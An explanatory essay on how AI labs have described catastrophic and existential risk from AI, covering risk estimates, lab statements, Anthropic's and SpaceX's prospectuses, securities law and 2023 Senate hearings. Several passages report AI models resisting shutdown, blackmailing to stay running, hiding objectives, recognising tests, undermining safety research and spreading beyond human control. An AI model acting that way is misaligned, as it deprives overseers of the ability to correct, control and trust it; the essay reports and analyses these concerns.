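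His criticism does not affect the figure of 80 million expected deaths, which counts only people alive now. But it matters when choosing between preventing extinction and preventing a smaller catastrophe. If we don't count an astronomical number of future lives, a 1 percent chance of extinction is no worse than a 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people.

### A risk that depends on choices

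In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, people can make the risks "very small". All these calculations can make the probability seem like a fact about the world that someone could measure, but he writes that he never saw building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

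The expert panel's answers fit this view, since its estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The answers also help explain why informed people give such different numbers. Two researchers could agree on every technical question and still disagree about whether companies and governments will act sensibly.

Estimates are still needed despite Amodei's reply. Choices change the probability, but somebody has to judge how high it is under the plan that companies are actually following. His own 25 percent presumably included a guess about how people would behave. He also doesn't say what probability counts as "very small" or how to test whether the risk has fallen that far, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies. And one company can't choose for the others, so a careful developer could do everything right and still face a large risk from a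 careless competitor.

### Deciding with a rough range

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow the disagreement in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent among the skeptics and 20 percent among the concerned group. A combined estimate depends on which average one chooses. The ordinary average of the two medians is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the high figure, is about 1.5 percent.

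Suppose the narrowest defensible estimate of the probability of extinction this century is 0.1 to 10 percent, and that some policy would reduce the risk, whatever it is, by a tenth.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |

Outside testing, better containment of experimental models and prompt reporting of accidents would be worth their cost in every row if together they could achieve such a reduction. Even a hundredth of that reduction would save 8,000 expected lives in the top row. These measures would also help against the smaller disasters that the panel thinks more likely than not, so the case for them doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

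The probability of catastrophe matters most when deciding whether to halt AI development for a long time. If each year without advanced AI led to 1.2 million deaths, as in the earlier example, a ten-year halt would lead to 12 million. In expectation, the halt would lose more lives than it saved in the first two rows, save far more than it lost in the third, and break even at a risk of 1.5 percent. Existing estimates of the risk are least able to settle this kind of decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called even a 10 percent risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times. Few people would disagree, but that doesn't show that the risk is 10 percent.

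Governments could prepare the costly measures in advance and use them only if the evidence got worse. This would work only if the two sides agreed on what counts as worse, and the 2023 groups looked hard for such evidence. Their most useful question was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

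## How have the labs described the danger in public?

In their main public statements, the labs describe the danger in words and almost never give probabilities. Readers have to infer what disaster a company has in mind, its scale and cause, and how likely the company thinks it is from phrases such as "grievous harm" and "boundless downside". OpenAI's wording has changed several times since 2018, and in 2026 it depended heavily on which executive was writing.

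### From a rushed race to extinction, 2018–2023

In its Charter, published in April 2018 when it had no commercial product, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter doesn't say how large the harm could be or mention extinction. OpenAI's most specific worry was that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore made the unusual promise to stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also concluded that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

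In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI described the danger in graver terms. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it named "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption" as risks of AGI. It said a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Some people in the field think such risks are fictitious. In the document's best-known line, OpenAI said it would be delighted if they were right, but would "operate as if these risks are existential".

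That line sets a rule of conduct without committing OpenAI to any view of how likely disaster is. The test of such a rule is what the company does. OpenAI called for independent audits before new releases and for the most advanced projects to eventually limit how fast they increase computing power. It also planned to keep releasing models, so that society could adapt gradually and nobody would have only one chance to get AGI right. It did not think that stopping development forever was possible or desirable.

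Less than two weeks later, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which compares the likely impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and gives two reasons for concern. The first, a technical one, is that people may be unable to check the work of a system more competent than they are, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's mistakes. The second is that rapid change could upset economies and the balance of power between nations, which could be catastrophic in itself and could also push developers to be careless.

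Anthropic did not say how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It described three scenarios and what it would do in each:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and the side effects of automation. Anthropic's work would mostly speed up the benefits.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to find safe training methods and spread them.
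- In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "essentially unsolvable", so nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic would collect the evidence and sound the alarm.

Anthropic's statement explained more clearly than any other lab statement of the period how the company's plans depended on the facts, but it gave no probabilities for the scenarios and no test that an outsider could use to tell them apart. Anthropic also pointed out that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so well-behaved models would prove little. It said it should therefore assume the worst scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence against it, but didn't specify what evidence would be sufficient.

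In May 2023, OpenAI's Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They expected superintelligence to be more powerful than any earlier technology, for good and for ill. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo* that they called for an international agency to inspect the most advanced systems.

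The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the most widely quoted warning, followed on May 30. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Sutskever, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. Signatories outside the companies included Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and a member of Congress.

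The sentence gives no probability, cause or remedy. Someone could sign it whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. It covers a plague that people engineer with AI's help as well as a takeover by machines. The center wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously, and a vaguer sentence attracts more signatures. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked labs in an open letter to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but none of the three chief executives signed that letter.

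By signing the statement, the heads of three leading labs publicly called extinction a real risk. Their signatures don't show that they expected it or agreed on what to do. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

### A wider range of harms in 2025

In its 2025 page on safety and alignment, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single moment when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which could teach developers how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Under its earlier view, developers could prepare for AGI only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI gave this as its reason for at first withholding GPT-2, a text generator it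 announced in 2019.

The change was less sudden than this account implies. In 2023, OpenAI was already calling the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and arguing for gradual release, so the view of AGI as a single moment fits its position in 2019 much better than its position in 2023.

OpenAI changed how it presented existential risk after 2023. In 2023, it worked on the assumption that the risks of AGI as a whole were existential. In 2025, it gave each kind of failure its own range, from problems that already exist to an irrecoverable loss for humanity, and said it would deal with each risk according to its impact and "how much we can affect it today". It now mentioned censorship and phishing before the worst outcome, but that outcome had hardly changed, since an irrecoverable loss of human thriving is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

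The 2025 version better describes what AI does, because most of its present harms are not existential. It is less clear about which harm OpenAI would sacrifice most to avoid. The phrase about what OpenAI can affect today could also lead it to favor familiar problems over the worst ones, which are often the ones nobody yet knows how to reduce. The wording alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders had become less worried or only wrote about their worries differently.

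Google DeepMind published its fullest account of the danger in April 2025. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) address "severe harm", which they define as an incident consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity". They deliberately set no threshold, leaving society to decide the cases between two extremes. A fatal self-driving car crash doesn't qualify, because fatal crashes happen regularly, while existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" clearly do.

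Shah and colleagues sort the causes into four areas:

| Area | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend | The AI gives confident answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI doesn't know that its action will do harm | An AI running a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance |
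| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | A race between developers lowers safety standards |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on misuse and misalignment. DeepMind thinks ordinary testing should catch most mistakes and that a single developer can do little about structural risks. It leaves risks specific to superintelligence for later work. The paper considers AI that matches or beats 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which DeepMind thinks is plausible by 2030. DeepMind assumes that capabilities won't make large jumps unless inputs such as computing power do too. That assumption lets it test safeguards step by step, although it accepts that the steps could come very quickly if AI automates research. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*,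 found the 2030 date notable because it came from a "typically quite understated" organization.

Most people probably learned of this work from a blog post that four of its authors published at the same time. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) start with potential benefits: faster diagnoses, personalized education and help with climate change. They write that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". Their example of misalignment is an AI that, when asked to book movie tickets, hacks the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. The post mentions severe harms but doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction". Nothing in it is false, and a blog post has to simplify, but someone who read only the post could reasonably conclude that Google DeepMind was worried about harms on the scale of stolen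 seats and misleading content.

That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. It also predicted that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant" and asked for minimal extra regulation of AI at about its current level of capability. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* called the page a "stark public warning", though only about two sentences of it fit that description.

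### Several voices in 2026

Amodei's January essay describes the possible disasters more vividly than any of these. He lists five risks: that AI acts on its own against people, that individuals use it for destruction, that the powerful use it to take control, that it disrupts the economy, and that rapid progress has indirect effects nobody foresaw. The first three could kill or subjugate most of humanity. For the fourth, he repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even as the economy grows by perhaps 10 to 20 percent a year. He fears an "underclass" of people whose skills no employer needs, and fortunes so large that their owners could control governments. His examples of the fifth include a new religion that AI invents and people who let AI tell them what to do all day.

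He writes, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. He asks for a ban on selling advanced chips to China and for transparency laws, followed by stricter rules if stronger evidence appears. But he also imagines a national security official who calls the country of geniuses the gravest threat in a century, "possibly ever". The disclaimer about certainty comes near the start of a long essay, and the scenarios that follow are more memorable.

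Amodei also criticizes people who discussed AI risk in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". His own essay draws on science fiction and horror, though its proposals are much more moderate than its imagery. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, takes section titles from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and ends with civilizations on thousands of worlds facing the same test.

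OpenAI executives described the danger in different ways within five months. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, mainly feared that "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence, and promised to make AI available to as many people as possible. He mentioned engineered pathogens and the need to prevent catastrophic harm, but called the old concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". In September, Pachocki asked for "extreme caution" and wrote about "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He expected some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them.

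Three days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), presented the same concern as a policy issue in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He cites Pachocki's phrase but introduces the stakes with new medicines, stronger infrastructure and economic opportunity. He defines misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent, and adds that this requires neither consciousness nor malice. He describes the danger as AI's abilities outpacing the institutions that govern it.

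The change since April is partly a response to events, since by September OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face break-in and had just released a much more capable model. It also partly reflects these people's jobs, because a chief scientist and a head of policy write for different readers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further than Lehane in a personal essay. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He called a real loss of control "entirely possible" unless people act.

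By November 30, Altman's emphasis had moved toward Pachocki's. He and Brockman argued in a joint statement that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI as saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. Altman now wanted to limit how intelligent AI becomes, which addresses a different danger from his April goal of spreading superintelligence widely.

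### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Not every large developer has used this language. When the extinction statement came out, the organizers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, "but notably not Meta". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". Two years later, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence". He acknowledged new safety concerns in a couple of sentences, but he was more worried that other companies would use superintelligence to replace people's work instead of giving people power over their own lives.

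Microsoft's position is closer to that of the labs. In November 2025 it started a "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman, who had signed the extinction statement as head of another company. Suleyman accepts that nobody knows how to contain or align a system that becomes smarter than people and keeps improving. He proposes building AI for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and limiting its autonomy. He therefore presents the danger as coming from a kind of AI that Microsoft has chosen not to build.

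Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has often sounded more alarmed than the heads of the other labs. He has put the risk to humanity as high as 20 percent, and two of xAI's co-founders are among the signatories. But at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. xAI's risk policy of August 2025 covered misuse and loss of control. To address loss of control, the company committed to releasing models only if they lied less than half the time on a standard honesty test, which is a modest safeguard given Musk's estimate of the risk.

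### The main statements compared

| Statement | Harm named | Size | Main cause | Certainty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Harm to humanity; concentrated power | Not given | Misuse; a rushed race | Timing of AGI uncertain | Build AGI, but help a careful rival that gets close first |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Misuse, accidents, disruption, misaligned superintelligence | "Existential" as a working assumption | People and AI | Unsure, but acts as if the risk is real | Release gradually; slow down at critical points |
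| Anthropic, March 2023 | Catastrophe from unsafe AI or social upheaval | Depends on the scenario | Unreliable training; rapid change | Openly unsure | Study safety on the most capable models |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | All of humanity | Not given | No probability | Make it a global priority |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, disruption | From one person to irrecoverable loss | People, AI and the pace of change | From "already present to speculative" | Release, observe and improve |
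| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | "Severe harm" | No threshold; existential risk is a clear case | Mainly misuse and misalignment | Highly unsure about dates | Prepare before the evidence is clear |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Five risks | From lost jobs to extinction | AI, its users, governments and markets | A real risk, but not inevitable | Safety research, transparency laws and chip controls |

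The labs have always presented the danger as large, but they have described its cause in different ways. In 2018 OpenAI mostly blamed haste. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were also writing about systems with aims of their own, and later statements have added a growing list of social and economic harms. In every case, the conclusion leaves room for the company to keep building AI.

### Danger next to benefit

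The labs rarely mention the danger without the benefits. In 2023, OpenAI referred to "boundless downside and boundless upside". Google DeepMind's blog post opens with the benefits, and when Lehane explains what is at stake, he puts new medicines and economic opportunity ahead of the risks. Amodei separates the two more than most, describing the benefits in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and the risks in 2026.

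Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in 2000 that people who read about the high benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, often judged its risks to be lower, even though they had learned nothing new about the risks. The researchers proposed that people base both judgments on their overall feeling about the technology. A lab's page that opens with cures for disease may therefore make the warning that follows seem milder.

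Labs can still reasonably mention both the danger and the benefits, since delaying AI would do harm too. The comparison misleads when it implies that people must accept the danger to get the benefits. Many safeguards would reduce the danger without giving up the medicines, and a delayed cure can still arrive later, whereas extinction can't be undone. The word "boundless" is especially unhelpful because nobody can weigh one unlimited quantity against another.

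### Nuclear weapons, pandemics and building codes

The extinction statement popularized the comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, director Dan Hendrycks cited pandemics to argue for preparing early, because few people had worried about them before COVID-19. He cited nuclear war to argue that countries can cooperate against a shared danger. Amodei compares selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

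Such comparisons give readers a sense of the danger's size that abstract words don't, and they also suggest a remedy. Comparing AI to a nuclear weapon makes inspectors and treaties seem natural. In November 2025, OpenAI compared AI safety to building codes and cybersecurity, which suggests technical standards that an industry develops as it goes along.

The nuclear comparison is a fair way to say how much priority AI risk deserves, if the risk is anywhere near the estimates that many researchers give. But it is misleading about the evidence, because people have seen what a pandemic and an atomic bomb can do, and nobody has seen AI kill on that scale. The comparison also works less well for control, since inspectors can count warheads but can't easily count copies of a program. Advanced chips are a closer match, because few companies can make them.

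Building codes are a poor model for superintelligence if OpenAI is right that it could be catastrophic. Cities learned much of what is in their fire codes from fires that killed people. Shah and colleagues call this method "observe and mitigate" and argue that it is right for most risks but can't work for severe harms, because the first one could be too large to learn from.

Shah and colleagues use a nuclear example more precisely, citing Manhattan Project scientists who worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and ruled it out by calculation before the first test. The example supports settling some questions in advance, but also shows how much harder this is for AI. The physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to calculate an answer, whereas Pachocki writes that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike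 its training, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

### AI as something that will happen anyway

According to Tiền Phong, OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Amodei writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, and calls the idea of stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.

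Governments write about AI in a similar way. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach analyzed the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and the government as the leader who would guide the country through the disruption. The labs' statements follow much the same pattern, with the company in the government's place. This leads readers to ask who should build such systems rather than whether anyone should. It also makes the company appear to be responding to a danger that it is helping to create.

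The claim combines three others that need separate evidence. The first, that nobody could prevent advanced AI forever, is very likely true because the methods are widely known. The second, that nobody could slow it for a few years, is less clear. Amodei thinks export controls could hold back China long enough for democracies to proceed more carefully, and by September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace. The third, that one company's withdrawal would make little difference, depends on how far ahead that company is.

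History is a limited guide to whether AI development can be stopped. Scientists have cloned many other mammals but have largely refrained from cloning people. That restraint was much easier because human cloning was never worth trillions of dollars. It is fair to call AI development hard to stop, but calling it inevitable goes beyond the evidence. Believing it is inevitable is also convenient for anyone who wants to continue.

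### Admitting uncertainty

The labs often say they could be wrong. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments had been "wrong, often laughably so", and that its own work might have biased it. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it didn't have all the answers or even all the questions.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how admitting uncertainty affects readers' trust, using news items about subjects such as unemployment and migration. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower lowered it more. The experiments concerned present facts, so the results may not carry over to forecasts about superintelligence, but they suggest that the labs could give rough ranges without losing much credibility.

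The uncertainty is warranted, given how widely expert estimates differ. But a company that says something "could" be catastrophic can claim to have been right whether or not a catastrophe happens. Admitting doubt is more useful when the company also explains what would change its mind. Anthropic's three scenarios are a start, because they tie the company's actions to how hard safety turns out to be. Amodei likewise says he would support much stronger action if there were stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", but he doesn't say what that evidence would be.

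## Do the labs tell investors and lawmakers the same thing?

A company that sells shares can face lawsuits for leaving out a danger, while a chief executive who speaks to senators or signs a pledge at the White House can mostly choose which dangers to raise. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported from a leaked draft that Anthropic would warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The next day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a safety accord with President Trump that covers hacking and biological and chemical threats.

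### Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus, which a company files with a securities regulator before selling shares to the public, must list material risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors.

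Most of those pages cover ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff, buying enough computing power and relying on a few large customers. The best-known warning takes up a small part of them, and in it Anthropic reports a concern without quite saying that it shares it. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as writing that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk. Anthropic adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse advanced systems, copy them, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

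Anthropic is more direct in a second passage, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). There the company writes that sufficiently advanced AI could pose existential risks "to society" if developers are not responsible. It says it works to reduce these risks but gives "no assurance that our efforts will be successful". Many headlines replaced "existential" with "extinction", although Bostrom's definition of "existential" also covers permanent disasters that leave people alive.

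*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". Amodei's January essay supports his criticism, because it spent many pages on how AI might kill or subjugate most of humanity, while the filing gave investors a few sentences on the subject.

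The filing is more specific about how control could fail. Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail" to keep themselves running. According to International Business Times UK, it presents this as a concern about future systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* points out, however, that such behavior has already occurred. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario involving a fictional company.

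Anthropic also tells investors that its safety tests may not work. In the September draft, it called models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. In the public version, Anthropic says that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company adds that its models increasingly do its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. The admission about testing is more useful than the phrase about humanity because it gives readers a reason to discount the reassuring test results that Anthropic publishes elsewhere.

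Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company doubts insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. The nuclear power industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, so Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. Insurance matters only if people survive to make claims, so Anthropic's warning is about a disaster well short of extinction.

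### Harm to people, restated as harm to the company

Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, damaged reputation and legal liability, because risk factors are written as if the worst thing that can happen to an investor is losing money. The filing largely matches that prediction. Anthropic writes that models might improve too fast for adequate safeguards, and that this "could adversely affect our business". It also warns that a serious accident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules for the whole industry.

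The translation has some logic, though it sounds callous. Extinction would kill people whether or not they owned Anthropic's shares, so the risk of it is no reason to buy a different stock. But a wave of regulation after an accident would hurt Anthropic's shareholders more than most people. A prospectus is meant to help investors decide whether to buy, so it is a poor place to look for a company's full view of a danger to everyone. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI therefore needs a second prospectus, on the risks to the public.

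Anthropic also gives investors a different emphasis on speed. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and said that new models drive its revenue. According to Mowshowitz, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to do much of the work of improving AI, and that most of Amodei's pacing proposals need the whole industry to take part. The two messages are compatible, since Amodei asked for a slowdown that rivals would join, but someone who read only the essay would probably expect a more cautious business plan.

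The draft also did not say how much Anthropic spends on safety, though the company called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Anthropic had given the public more useful information, saying that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

### The SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, went public in June. Risk factors take up about 38 of the 277 pages in its IPO filing, or 14 percent, compared with 28 percent for Anthropic. Those 38 pages cover SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI.

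SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes a risk factor on laws that affect its AI products and the social network X, which mainly covers harms that regulators and courts are already examining. The company warns that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot, Grok, could produce explicit, deceptive or abusive material. It discloses investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people used its AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of children. It also lists an Irish privacy inquiry and a US inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children.

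The same passage lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the rules that could "delay or halt deployment of new systems". Legislators wrote both laws to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the passage presents them to SpaceX investors as possible costs.

SpaceX warns that returning rockets will fly over populated land and could break up, and that a cyberattack on its satellites could set off a chain of collisions that leaves whole orbits unusable. But none of its warnings about Grok describes a risk close to Musk's own estimate of the risk to humanity. Hindustan Times reported that Reuters could think of few if any companies before Anthropic that had suggested to investors that their product might lead to human extinction.

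Musk has sounded at least as alarmed as Amodei in public, so their level of concern can't fully explain the difference between the filings. AI is only one of SpaceX's businesses, and Grok had more immediate legal problems. Anthropic sells almost nothing except AI, and it has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously.

### How securities law shapes a warning

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact or leaves out one that it should have included. The company has almost no defense, even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and bankers can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages can't exceed the shares' offering price, but the total could still be very large, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, according to Direct Message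 News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that when an event may never happen, courts should weigh both its probability and its size. A very large harm can therefore be material even if it is unlikely. People use similar expected-value reasoning about extinction.

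Suppose some event would wipe out a company worth $2 trillion, the top of the range that analysts expected for Anthropic. The expected loss is $20 billion if the event has a 1 percent chance of happening, and $500 billion if it has a 25 percent chance. A careful lawyer would want a warning in both cases and could use the same sentence, since "could pose" is true of both.

Companies tend to list too many risks because leaving out a material one can cost billions, while adding a paragraph takes a few hours of legal work and perhaps leads to an awkward headline. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discourages generic warnings and requires a short summary when the risk section runs past 15 pages, a length that Anthropic exceeded six times over. The SEC doesn't check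 whether the warnings are right, and the cover of every prospectus, including Anthropic's, states that the agency has not judged its accuracy.

By October, Anthropic's lawyers had little choice but to disclose the danger. Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates of it were already public, and shareholders who later sued over an omission could have quoted both. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the lawyers would word "a doozy of a risk factor".

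The warning is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers considered the risk to be material, but weak evidence of how probable its executives think a catastrophe is. It will become weaker evidence of the executives' views if other companies copy it. The headline of a report in the trade publication Law360, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026), suggests that the filing will influence later ones. Once one lab has listed the danger, a rival's lawyers would find it hard to explain why they left it out, whatever the rival's executives believed.

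Risk factors still carry some information. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that US companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, and that investors took notice. But researchers cannot compare a warning about extinction with what later happens to the company that issued it, as they can with a warning about debt or lawsuits.

The law also discourages companies from describing a problem they already have as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had warned of possible security failures without disclosing one it had already found. Specific past events are therefore more informative than warnings about what "could" happen. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* gives an example from the filing, a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to attack about 30 targets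 and got into a few.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and closed 17 percent above the offer price despite the warning. Some buyers may have thought it was boilerplate. Others may have believed it but reasoned that avoiding the stock would not make them safer.

### Two Senate hearings in 2023

Lying to a congressional committee is a crime, but witnesses face no penalty for giving vague answers or leaving out dangers. On May 16, 2023, Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal read out a line Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman responded by talking about jobs.

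Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared most that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. He had been less explicit with senators than with the public, even after a senator quoted his own words about humanity's existence.

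His proposals were stronger than his description of the danger. He asked for safety standards, independent audits, and a new agency that would license the most capable AI and could revoke those licenses. He said the standards should test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He also suggested that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for requiring a license.

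Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on July 25 and was more explicit. He divided the risks by when they might arrive:

- Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already present or about to be.
- Within two or three years, AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Whether this forecast came true is a separate question.
- Later, people might struggle to control more autonomous systems, and at the extreme a powerful enough AI could threaten humanity as a whole.

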